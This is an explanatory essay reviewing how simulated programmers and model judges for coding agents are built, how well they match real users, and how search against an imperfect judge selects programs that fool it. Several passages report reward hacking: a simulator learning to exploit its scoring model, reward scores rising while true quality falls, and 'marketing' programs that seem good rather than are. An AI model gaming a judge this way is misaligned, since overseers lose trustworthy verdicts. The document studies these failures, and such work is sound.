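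The number of copies makes the question more pressing. A thousand copies that each work for one subjective hour would together experience a thousand hours of code review, possibly dull or unpleasant, and each would then end. Hanson predicts in his book that emulations would see such an ending as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. But he is describing a society that is used to copying and has selected its workers, and our programmer might feel quite differently. In his 1994 essay, Hanson also warns that thieves could force stolen copies to work as slaves, and that torture would leave no direct physical evidence.

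Asking the programmer's permission isn't enough, because a copy may change its mind while it works. Suppose the programmer agrees on Monday morning and the operator saves the copy right afterwards. Every restarted copy will remember agreeing and will probably be willing to begin. If most of them want to stop by the end of the hour, the next restart erases that objection with the rest of the hour's memories. The operator would have to record what the copies say at the end and give it some weight.

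One way around the problem is to predict the programmer's verdict without running a copy. In Christiano's 2012 proposal, for example, the AI only reasons about what the emulated person would decide. A commenter objected that in practice the AI might have to run the emulation to find out. A cruder model, fitted to the programs that someone has accepted and rejected, doesn't reproduce the organisation of that person's brain. The gradual-replacement argument therefore gives no reason to think such a model is conscious, though it doesn't prove that the model isn't.

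## How are simulated programmers built today, and how closely do they match real ones?

Every simulated programmer built so far is of this cruder kind. Most are general language models with written instructions about whom to imitate, and a few have been further trained on messages from human users. Researchers built them mainly to test coding agents, which need someone to answer their questions and complain about their work. Most evidence is therefore about what simulators write during a session, and much less is about whether they would accept and reject the same programs as a real person.

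### Why an old session can't simply be replayed

A recorded session contains every message the programmer sent, so the easiest way to simulate the programmer would be to send the same messages to a new agent. Suppose the recorded agent kept the older of Rosa's two records and the programmer wrote, "No, keep the other one." A new agent that kept the newer record from the start would get the same message and might switch to the older one. If the new agent also sorted the list, which the recorded agent never did, the recording would contain no message about that.

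*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with the first problem by turning the messages into a conditional script. For each session, a model infers what the user wanted and what prompted each later message. During a replay, the simulator receives a summary of every agent turn. It stays silent by default, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to look at something external. It would send the complaint about Rosa only if the new agent had kept the older record.

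The script still follows the content and order of the original messages, so it is of little use when an agent goes wrong in a new way. It also requires a recorded session with recoverable code, a clear user goal and a checkable outcome, and only 109 of 11,260 sessions qualified.

### From messages to intents

Kim and colleagues tried to capture the reason behind each message, so that the simulator could write new ones. In their system, SWE-WhatIf, a language model reads the whole recording and writes an *intent model*, which lists the user's intents, meaning the separate outcomes or pieces of information the user wanted. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it, and some also have conditions for when the user would raise or drop it.

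In one recording, the user wanted a small patch to a command-line tool. One of its commands was to print its help text whenever someone gave it an input but none of its options. In simplified form, the intent model was:

| Intent | Criteria | When the user raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Print the help text | It appears in the case described, and the command otherwise works as before | In the opening request |
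| Put the patch on a new branch (a separate line of development) | The branch holds all the changes, and they appear nowhere else | At any time |
| Review the changes | The agent reviews them and either approves or asks for revisions | Once the help text works |
| Add a hint explaining why the help text appears | The hint appears, and adding it is a small change | Only if a review suggests it |

One agent drafts the intent model, a second looks for mistakes and a third corrects them. The second agent checks, for example, that no criterion requires a particular function name when another would do, a fault OpenAI found in the tests of SWE-bench Verified. A typical session has six user messages and produces five intents with ten criteria in total. Building the model costs about $3, and each simulated reply costs less than a cent.

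During a replay, an intent is *blocked* until its conditions hold, *open* once the simulated user could mention it, and *raised* once they have. It becomes *dropped* if new information makes it pointless, and *abandoned* if the agent makes no progress on it for four turns in a row. Separately, each criterion is met or unmet, and an intent is satisfied when all its criteria are met. After every agent turn, the simulator goes through three steps:

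1. Assess. A language model checks the agent's work against the criteria of the intents raised so far, and checks whether any outstanding conditions now hold.
2. Update. Ordinary code changes the states accordingly.
3. Respond. A language model picks which intents to mention, drafts a message and rewrites it in the user's style. The style comes from simple counts of things like message length, capital letters and how often the user writes "please".

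In one replay of the help-text session, the new agent's patch printed the help text even when someone used an option. The patch failed one of the two criteria, so the simulator asked for a fix. After the fix, the review intent opened, and the simulator sent the same review command as the real user had. The new agent couldn't run the command, a problem that hadn't occurred in the recording, so the simulator asked it to review the changes itself. That review didn't suggest a hint, and the simulator never asked for one, though it did in another replay where the review suggested it.

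The replay ends when every intent is satisfied, dropped or abandoned, or when nothing has changed for seven turns. A separate model then scores the result. It has a list of goals drawn from the recording and marks each as met or not, without seeing the simulated user's messages. Kim and colleagues adjust this score for the effort that the agent demanded:

score = success × (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1)

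The formula adds 1 to each message count to include the opening request. Suppose an agent meets 80 per cent of the goals. After the opening request, the real user sent five messages and the simulated user needed seven. The score is 80 × 6/8 = 60. If the simulated user had needed only three, the score would be 80 × 6/4 = 120.

Scores above the success rate are common. Over 58 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 met 65.3 per cent of the goals but scored 81.6, so its replays generally took fewer messages than the real sessions had. Opus 5.5 may need less correcting than the recorded agents did, but the score also rises if the simulated user sends fewer messages because it overlooks things the real user would have mentioned.

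### Simulators of users in general

Other simulators imitate a type of user rather than a specific person. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes 75 tasks from existing benchmarks, each with a complete list of requirements, and gives the list to a simulated user rather than to the agent. The simulated user starts with a vague request and reveals the requirements one at a time. Its personality is based on the most common type of user in SWE-chat, a terse senior developer who corrects details. It can search the agent's files before replying but can't run the program. *SWE-Journey* (2026) uses four such personalities, also drawn from real sessions.

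The choice of simulated user affects how well the coding agent scores. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7 per cent of the tasks when it had the full list of requirements at the start and 26.7 per cent when it had to get them from a simulated user. It solved 22.7 per cent with Opus 4.7 as the user and 30.7 per cent with GPT-5.5, a difference of six tasks out of 75. GPT-5.5 searched the agent's files more than four times as often as Opus 4.7 and gave more detailed criticism. The simulated user also caused some of the failures. When another model sorted the causes of 287 failed sessions, about 12 per cent of the labels it assigned were for requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned.

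All these simulators are models trained to be helpful assistants, which may prepare them poorly to play an impatient customer. The alternative is to train a model on what users write. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) first trained a fairly small model to predict the user's next message in real conversations. It then used a dataset in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, and trained the model to write such a thought before each message. Finally, it rewarded the model for acting in 13 awkward ways found in the data, such as gradually changing the requirements or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

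Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, object to training a model to match the one message that a user actually sent, since the same person could have said many other things. Their method rewards a message for being hard to tell apart from the person's own. A second model sees some of the user's earlier messages and two possible next ones, one real and one generated. It gives a score s from 1 (the real one is clearly the user's) to 7 (the generated one is). The reward is

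r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 means the simulator gains nothing by seeming much more like the user than the real user does. In early experiments without the cap, the simulator learned to exploit the scoring model.

### How similar the replies are

Kim and colleagues compared several simulators on 89 recorded sessions. Each simulator wrote its own reply at every point where the real user had replied. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then rated how similar the simulated and real replies were in content and in style. The ratings convert to a scale from 0 to 100.

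| Simulator | Content | Style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of intents, no personality | 36.6 | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| SWE-Interact | 36.3 | 33.6 | 35.0 |
| SWE-Together | 49.0 | 53.7 | 51.3 |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.5 | 57.0 | 53.2 |

SWE-WhatIf ranked first, but its lead over SWE-Together came almost entirely from style. Both scored near the middle of the scale on content. When each simulator had to write three replies in a row, building on its own earlier ones, SWE-WhatIf's average fell to 44.9 and SWE-Together's to 40.4. On reworded versions of the sessions, the two scored about the same.

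These scores would probably be lower on sessions that the simulators weren't built from. SWE-WhatIf built each intent model from the whole recording, including the replies it then had to reproduce, and SWE-Together's script contains the user's later messages word for word. The test therefore mainly measures whether a simulator can express a wish it was already given at the right moment. A judge of new programs would also have to predict wishes that aren't in the record.

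The same is true of the simulator in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026). It works from a summary of everything the developer asked for in the session. A language model compared the simulator's requests with the real developer's in 171 replays. The simulator's requests covered everything the developer had asked for in 59.65 per cent of the replays, overlapped in part in 29.82 per cent, and had nothing in common with the developer's in 10.53 per cent.

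These figures cover only replays in which both the simulator and the real developer made a request after the opening one. In the experiment's main comparison, the simulated developer made a further request in only 25 to 31 per cent of replays and accepted the agent's first attempt in the rest. The figures therefore exclude those acceptances, which are the verdicts that matter most for a judge.

Wu and colleagues measured something slightly different, called intent coverage. It combines recall, the share of the original user's requests that the simulator expressed, with precision, the extent to which its messages stayed within what the user had wanted. Recall counts for 70 per cent and precision for 30. Coverage was between 0.70 and 0.72 with six of the seven coding agents they tested, and 0.68 with GPT-5.5. This narrow range suggests that the agents all faced roughly the same user, which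 is useful when comparing them. A perfect score isn't the goal, because a good agent may fulfil some requests before the simulator makes them.

### Whether the copy objects to the right things

Kim and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to judging. For each recording, a model listed the agent's actions that the user had objected to. Two new agents then did the same task, one told to repeat those actions and the other told to avoid them. A faithful copy of the user should object more to the first agent, so the second agent's adjusted score should be better.

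With SWE-WhatIf as the simulator, the agent that avoided actions the user disliked scored 66.3 per cent in the comparisons, where chance would give 50. The other simulators gave results between 50.6 and 55.6 per cent, too close to chance to count as evidence. Even a perfect copy of the user might not reach 100 per cent, since an agent that avoids old mistakes can still make new ones. But the agent that deliberately repeated what the user disliked won 23 of the 89 tasks and tied on 14.

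To find out why, Kim and colleagues had a model look for four kinds of error in the simulated users' messages. For each kind, the table shows the share of replays with at least one such error.

| Simulator | Asked too early | Asked for extra work | Let something pass | Left out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of intents, no personality | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
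| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

"Let something pass" means the simulator let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in, or kept the session going after the real user had stopped. SWE-Together let something pass in nearly every replay, mostly because the agent had left the recorded path and no scripted message fitted. "Extra work" includes demanding to see the changes or have the checks rerun when the real user had not asked for this.

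The comparison put SWE-WhatIf's rivals at a slight disadvantage. All the simulators had to reply after every turn, whereas SWE-Together's normally replies only when it has a reason to. SWE-Interact's simulated user normally searches the agent's files, but couldn't do so here. The labels are also approximate. One researcher labelled 100 replays by hand, and these labels agreed with the model's substantially but not closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

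These errors would matter differently if the simulators were judging programs. Asking too early would do little harm, because the agent has to do the work anyway. A judge that lets things pass or leaves out a request will wrongly accept some programs, and one that asks for extra work will wrongly reject good programs or at least delay them. SWE-WhatIf would be prone to both, since it asked for unwanted work in half its replays and left out a request in a fifth of them.

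### What people make of their copies

Kim and colleagues asked 16 users of coding agents to judge simulated versions of themselves. Each user provided one of their own sessions, then read replays in which their simulation worked with three different agents. The users marked 49 per cent of the simulations' messages "Sounds like me", 38 per cent "Partly" and 13 per cent "Not like me". Thirteen agreed that the simulation worded its messages as they would, and 13 agreed that it made requests and reacted as they would. Five found it wordier or more formal than they were, and three said it kept insisting on something they would have let go. One simulation kept asking for a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access.

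This is the only test here in which the people being copied judged the copies, and most of them were fairly satisfied. But the test was easy, because participants only had to decide whether a message could be theirs, a plausible message is easy to accept as one's own, and each replay contained at most three messages. Participants didn't first write their own replies to the same agent, so the study didn't measure how often the copies would have said the same thing.

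Other studies tested whether strangers could tell simulated users from real ones. Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked them which user was real. They picked the simulated user 46 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But when Kim and colleagues gave a similar task to a language model, it separated SWE-Together's simulated users from the real ones almost perfectly over whole sessions. The model may have detected the passive replies, or the people may have read less carefully. Either way, the two results are compatible, and neither depends much on who the user was.

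Wang and colleagues at least showed their 360 judges some of the user's earlier messages. The judges then chose between the user's real next message and a generated one. They picked the generated message 57 per cent of the time in conversations with chatbots and 50 per cent of the time in Reddit discussions. The first result is odd for a measure of likeness, because it means strangers found the simulator's messages more typical of the user than the user's own.

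A simulated message can seem like the real user's without having the same content. Wang and colleagues also tested their simulator on a dataset not used to train it. A language model rated how much the simulator seemed like the real user, giving it an average of 3.9 out of 7, where 4 means unsure. The simulator scored 0.32 out of 1 for saying roughly what the user had said.

### Writing like a user and rating like one

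This difference matters for our programmer because a copy could write "no, the other one" exactly as the programmer would and still mean the wrong record. A copy that always chose the right record would be an excellent judge, even if its writing sounded nothing like the programmer's.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the two abilities separately. They used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order, in which a simulated customer deals with an AI agent. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and fill in a questionnaire about each conversation, then compared 31 simulators with these people. The overall score combines conversational behaviour, the agent's success rate and the questionnaire ratings. People compared with other people scored 92.7 out of 100, and the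 best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

Among the dozen general-purpose models whose results the main comparison lists, writing and rating came apart.

| | Communication style | Reaction to the agent's errors | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with other people | 87.4 | 93.5 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22.1 | 56.9 | 78.3 |

GPT-5.1 reacted to the agent's mistakes more like a person than any other model did, but its ratings were the furthest from people's. The closest ratings came from Claude 3 Haiku, which had the least human style. The models' ratings differed from one another by only a few points, so their ranking is tentative. The gap between the models and people was much larger, and the models were too generous. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18 per cent of the scale, and a simulated programmer with the same tendency would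 pass too many programs.

Simulated users can distort results even when they give no ratings. Phan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 act as the τ-bench agent and changed only the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with real people and in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent with three leading models, which tend to be clear and cooperative and so made its job easier. With two small models that had no special training for the role, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real people. With simulators trained to act as users, the rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure. Such training doesn't guarantee a good simulator, though, as the four trained models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on their index.

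A simulated customer can match real people on average but not on individual tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 τ-bench shopping tasks that an agent had attempted five times each with a simulated customer. They included three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five, so the average success rate was 50 per cent by design. With people in the United States as customers, the same agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, which is close to that average. But on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people, and on those where it had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded with 39.0 per cent.

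Part of the first gap is probably an effect of how the researchers chose the tasks. Tasks that fail five times out of five have often failed partly by chance, and would do better on another try with anyone. This can't explain the second gap as easily, since three out of five is near the middle of the range. The average difference across levels was 15.1 points. It was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulator was a much poorer stand-in for the second group.

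*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It contains 909 conversations in which people used an AI system for mathematics tutoring or document writing, along with their ratings. When simulators had a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings of the AI systems correlated with the human ratings at about 0.7 on both tasks. This is a rank correlation, so it does not measure whether the simulators' ratings are too high overall. Such a judge could be quite useful for choosing the best of ten candidates, but much less useful for deciding whether the best one is good enough.

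Kim and colleagues found a similar result for coding. They ranked five models by their scores with SWE-WhatIf and compared the order with a leaderboard based on real users' coding sessions. The two rankings differed on only one of the ten pairs of models. Five models is a very small sample, but ranking agents over dozens of sessions is easier than judging one program for one person, because many of the simulator's errors average out.

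None of these coding experiments had programmers accept or reject new programs and then checked whether their simulated copies gave the same verdicts. That would be the most direct test of a simulated judge, and it would be fairly simple to run. For example, the 16 participants could accept or reject each agent's final program before seeing their copy's decision.

### One person or the average person

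The closest thing to that test comes from outside programming. A *digital twin*, in this research, is a language model instructed to answer as a particular person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 survey questions. With the model GPT-4.1 mini, the twins predicted the people's answers in 17 tasks with an average accuracy of 71.72 per cent. The twins did well, given that people do not always answer consistently. People's own earlier answers predicted their later ones with only about 82 per cent accuracy, and the twins achieved 87.67 per cent of that figure.

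But a twin can be accurate without reflecting anything specific to the individual. Suppose that 80 per cent of programmers ignore capital letters in addresses. A twin that always answers "ignore them" will be right for those programmers and always wrong for the rest.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this pattern when models filled in a personality questionnaire as a particular person, based on text that person had written. Many of the models had a low average error simply because their answers stayed close to those of the average person, or to what the model treated as average. The clearest exceptions were a few combinations of model and personality trait, mostly with GPT-4. The study exposed the problem by looking separately at people with unusually high or low scores, for whom guessing the average doesn't work. A simulated programmer needs the same check, because its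 score on decisions where the real programmer differs from most others would be more informative than its overall score.

Huang and colleagues found little benefit from individual information in coding either. They used the past sessions of 13 developers to write personal instructions for a coding agent. Another model then scored the agent's work on new tasks from the same developers.

| Instructions | Score out of 100 |
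|---|---|
| None | 65.27 |
| From the developer's own sessions | 67.64 |
| From another developer's sessions | 67.75 |
| From all the developers' sessions together | 68.38 |

A stranger's instructions generally worked as well as the developer's own. This suggests that most of what a model learns from a programmer's record is true of programmers generally, although the test measured how well an agent did the job rather than how well anyone predicted a verdict. But on 12 tasks that resembled at least six of the developer's earlier sessions, the developer's own instructions beat the stranger's by about nine points. That difference comes from a single random split of the data, so it could be due to chance. If it holds up, a simulated copy of a programmer who has spent months on mailing lists might be useful for judging mailing-list functions but poor at judging anything else.

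### When the record has no evidence

Even a large record lacks evidence on most questions. Kim and colleagues say that the simulated user in SWE-WhatIf doesn't react to anything for which the recording has no relevant evidence. If a new agent fills the code with comments, and the real user never said anything about comments, the simulated user ignores them. It also never asks for anything that the real user didn't ask for in the recording, even if the new agent's work would have given the real user a new idea.

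This is a sensible choice for testing agents, because the alternative is to let a language model invent preferences, and SWE-WhatIf already asks for too much extra work. It is more dangerous for a judge, because silence has the same effect as approval. Suppose the recorded session took place before row 3 joined the mailing list. The intent model would then have two criteria, removing exact duplicates and keeping the original order. A new function merges Rosa's two rows and keeps her old surname. It meets both criteria and no condition applies, so the replay ends with every intent satisfied, even though the real programmer would have objected to the old surname.

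SWE-WhatIf also assumes that users accepted whatever they didn't object to. If our programmer once overlooked a function that mishandled capital letters, the recording counts as evidence that the result was fine. The copy may see more than the programmer did, since it reads every command the agent ran and a person might only skim them. But it reads them using the programmer's recorded criteria, none of which mentions capital letters.

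New evidence can fill such a gap only if somebody notices the gap. A test oracle can also return no verdict, and SWE-WhatIf's intent model contains the information needed for a rough version of this, because it links each criterion and condition to the part of the recording that supports it. When a new program differs from the recorded one in a way that no criterion covers, the simulated programmer could report the difference. For the mailing list, it could report in one line that the function merged two rows with different surnames and that the recording doesn't show which to keep.

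## What happens when programs are selected to please a model of the judge?

Tests of simulated programmers have mostly measured how they react to whatever an agent writes. When a simulated programmer serves as the judge, it also determines which programs are kept. A program can be kept because it is correct or because the judge misses its faults. The more candidates the system tries, the more likely it is to produce one with a fault the judge can't detect.

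### Learning approval from pairs of programs

A judge of general approval doesn't need to copy anyone in particular. Its builders can show people two programs for the same request and record which one they prefer. *BigCodeArena* (2025) gathered choices of this kind and kept 4,731 of them, discarding conversations in which no code had run. A *reward model* then learns to give every program a score, r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which program people will choose. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

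P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A program has a 50 per cent probability of being preferred to another with the same score, 73 per cent if it leads by one point and 95 per cent if it leads by three. If 73 per cent of people prefer the mailing-list function that keeps Rosa's newer record, that function should score about one point higher than the one that keeps her older record.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical recipe. The builders take an existing language model and add a final layer that turns its internal state into a single number. They then adjust the model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible under the formula. Each choice adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the program the person picked. If the model scores one program a point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks that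 program and 1.31 when they pick the other. *CodeScaler* (2026) uses the same formula to train a model that scores only code.

These scores can rank programs but can't show whether any of them is good enough. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. Someone who wants accept-or-reject verdicts has to set a threshold using other evidence. The model also learns whatever influenced the raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people rate under time pressure and may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

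### Asking a language model for a verdict

It takes less work to give a general language model the request, one or two programs and an instruction to judge them. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models this way on competition problems. Each pair contained one program that passed all of a problem's tests and one that failed at least one, and the judge couldn't run either. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the right program in 82 per cent of all pairs (guessing would give 50) and 62 per cent of the hardest pairs. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. When ten of the models scored programs one at a time from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs ended in a tie.

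Choosing among several programs is harder, because a single wrong program that looks better leads to the wrong choice. Jiang and colleagues also took sets of five programs and counted a success only if the judge preferred the right program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82 per cent of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but only 42 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro had written them itself. Gemini was the stronger programmer, and its mistakes were harder to spot. Bias towards its own programs probably didn't cause the drop, since no other judge did much better on that set.

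Two studies from late 2026 used newer judges and got very different results. Farrag had six models judge short Python and Java programs, some with planted bugs. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge coding agents' changes for real GitHub issues without running the code. Both studies compared the verdicts with test results, and Farrag also corrected many labels by hand.

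| Judge | Programs | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (Farrag) | short functions | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol (Li) | changes to real projects | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Li) | changes to real projects | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini (Li) | changes to real projects | 66.0% | 13.1% |

Before the corrections, Farrag's judges seemed to reject 10.6 per cent of correct programs. Many of those programs had real defects that the benchmark's makers had missed, so on short functions with clear requirements these judges are more accurate than some of the answer keys. Li's judges had a much harder job because they saw only the issue and the change, not the rest of the project, and the wrong changes were an agent's failed attempts at a fix rather than planted bugs. The tests in Li's benchmark also reject some valid changes, as OpenAI found, so the true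 rates of false acceptance are probably somewhat lower than measured, but they would still be far too high for a judge working alone.

### How often an accepted program is right

Even with a much better judge, most accepted programs can be wrong if right ones are rare. Suppose one candidate in 100 is right, and the judge accepts 95 per cent of right programs and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are right and the judge accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 590 accepted programs, about 16 per cent, are right.

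If three judges with these error rates must all accept a program, and their mistakes are independent, a right program passes with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857, and a wrong one with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125. The judges then accept about 86 right programs and 1.2 wrong ones, so about 98.6 per cent of the accepted programs are right.

Three identical copies of one judge would accept the same 590 programs, so the share of right programs would stay at 16 per cent. Real judges fall somewhere between identical and fully independent. If every judge accepts the same 1 per cent of wrong programs, and their other mistakes are independent, all three accept about 100 wrong programs along with the 86 right ones. The share of right programs is then about 46 per cent, even though four fifths of each judge's false accepts are independent.

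One correct program in 100 is a reasonable assumption for a random search or a very hard task, but too low for most work by today's agents. In Li's study, the agents' changes passed the tests 20 to 78 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent of the candidates are correct and GPT-6 Sol judges them with the error rates above, about 82 per cent of those it accepts are correct, a modest improvement.

### Mistakes that judges share

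In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities, working without contact with one another, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version passed 200 preliminary tests, but on a million further inputs, versions failed together significantly more often than they would have by chance.

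*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle containing three points. Many programs instead computed the circle passing through all three, which can be much larger. Programs written by different agents in different languages had this fault.

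Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. This drop overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and a vote easily removes the failures of one bad program. The worst trio still failed on 419 inputs.

Those experiments concern programs rather than judges, but language models that act as judges also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

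k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/φ, about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single judge did as well as the whole panel.

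The correlation may be different for code than for sentence pairs, but similar results come from quite different fields. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. Better models may not be more independent, since more accurate models tended to share more of their errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

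A simulated programmer and the model that writes the programs may well come from the same company, and might even be the same model with different instructions. In that case the program writer and the judge could misread "duplicates" in the same way, and the judge would approve the mistake.

### Why a faster judge makes a larger search riskier

Slowness partly protects human judges. A programmer who checks 20 candidates a day will probably never see the one program in 10,000 that would fool them completely, but a simulated programmer that checks 100,000 will come across about ten such programs.

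Suppose the quality of ordinary programs is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the quality plus a random error with the same distribution, and the system keeps the candidate with the highest score. With errors like these, searching more candidates always raises the average quality of the winner, from 1.1 with ten candidates to 2.3 with a thousand, even though about half of the winning score is error.

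The next case adds one program in 10,000 that has a quality of 0 but that the judge mistakenly scores at 10, well above any ordinary program's score.

| Candidates tried | Chance of meeting a program that fools the judge | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | about 0 |

The winner's score rises throughout the table, while its quality rises and then falls. Someone watching only the scores would have no reason to stop. The numbers are invented, and the pattern depends on whether a judge's rare mistakes are large compared with its ordinary ones, which an average error rate doesn't show. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) makes the same point about verifiers in general: selection changes what the verifier has to judge, so its error on typical outputs may not hold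 inside a search.

### Siren worlds

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a LessWrong post, takes this argument to its extreme. It was partly a response to Christiano's 2012 proposal, in which an emulated person with unlimited computing power decides what is good. In the post's scenario, people inspect possible futures and choose one, and an evil AI designs a future to pass the inspection while hiding as much suffering as possible. The AI would probably succeed, because a world is vastly more complicated than any set of inspection criteria, which leaves plenty of room for things the inspectors won't check.

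The post then considers the same search without an AI designing the futures. The deceptive future, which the post calls a siren world, is still one of the possible futures, so a complete search will find it even though no one designed it. Good worlds may outnumber siren worlds, since hiding suffering takes extra machinery, but the search picks the world that passes inspection best, not a random one that passes. A good world is optimised "for being good rather than seeming good", so it will lose to a *marketing world*, in which everything serves to impress the inspector. A marketing world needn't hide anything terrible, but nothing ensures that it is good.

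A marketing version of the mailing-list function might print a clear report of every duplicate it removes and work correctly on any list the programmer would think to try, but mishandle capital letters in one sign-up order that the programmer never tries. A plain function that gets every case right but prints nothing could easily score lower.

One commenter asked how anyone could search through possible universes, and how a siren that can't sing could seduce anybody. This is a fair objection to the original thought experiment, but it is weaker for software, since systems like AlphaEvolve already generate and score thousands of programs. But programs are also much easier to inspect than universes. The judge can run a short function as often as necessary, and twenty lines of code leave little room to hide anything. The argument is more worrying for large systems, which no judge can examine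 in full.

The same commenter compared the problem to overfitting. The post's author replied that the two are close but not the same. More data would average out the random noise that an overfitted model has learned, but more of the same approvals won't correct a search for approval, because its target is wrong.

### The Outcome Pump and the satisfied button

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about badly specified goals, describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair uses it to get his mother out of a burning building. He defines the outcome by her distance from the building's centre, and the gas main explodes and throws her body far away.

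The pump also has a Regret Button, which is meant to rule out outcomes the user would hate. The pump avoids futures in which the user presses the button, but not futures in which he regrets the outcome and can't press it. It therefore doesn't rule out a future in which a burning beam falls on the man before he can reach the button, and this is what happens.

A programmer on LessWrong suggested that the user wish only that they will later press a button marked "I am satisfied", and that they press it once their mother is safe. This way, the user, who knows what they want, judges the outcome and doesn't have to describe a rescue. But the user could also press the button by accident or during a stroke, and the pump would make those futures more likely too. The programmer therefore added a safety measure in which the user also rolls a die, and presses the button if it comes up six a certain number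 of times in a row.

The arithmetic is the same as for the judge who accepts 5 per cent of wrong programs. The pump keeps the first future in which someone presses the button, so the share of presses due to each cause depends on how likely each cause was beforehand. Suppose an accidental press has a one in ten million chance, and the user requires eight sixes, which have a chance of about one in 1.7 million. If a rescue has a one in a thousand chance, nearly every press will follow a real rescue. If a rescue has a one in a billion chance, about 85 per cent of presses will follow eight sixes and 14 per cent will be accidents.

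The die limits how hard the pump can search. An outcome much less likely than eight sixes will almost never happen, whether it is a miraculous rescue or a bizarre way of getting the button pressed. When the user sees eight sixes, they know that the wish has failed. A software search could similarly stop after a fixed number of candidates and report that it found nothing acceptable. This works only if the judge's worst mistakes are too rare to turn up among that many candidates, and for a model judge nobody knows in advance whether they are.

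### What experiments have found

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising a system against a fixed reward model. According to Li's summary, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward eventually falls, as in the table above. Li also cites a 2025 study in which training on human feedback made human evaluators more likely to accept the model's wrong answers, so human judges have the same weakness as simulated ones.

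Other experiments only select from the generator's output, without changing the generator. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each, and judges of varying quality then chose one answer per question.

| How the answer was chosen | Share right |
|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 77% |
| Judge with 10% of its verdicts reversed | 53% |
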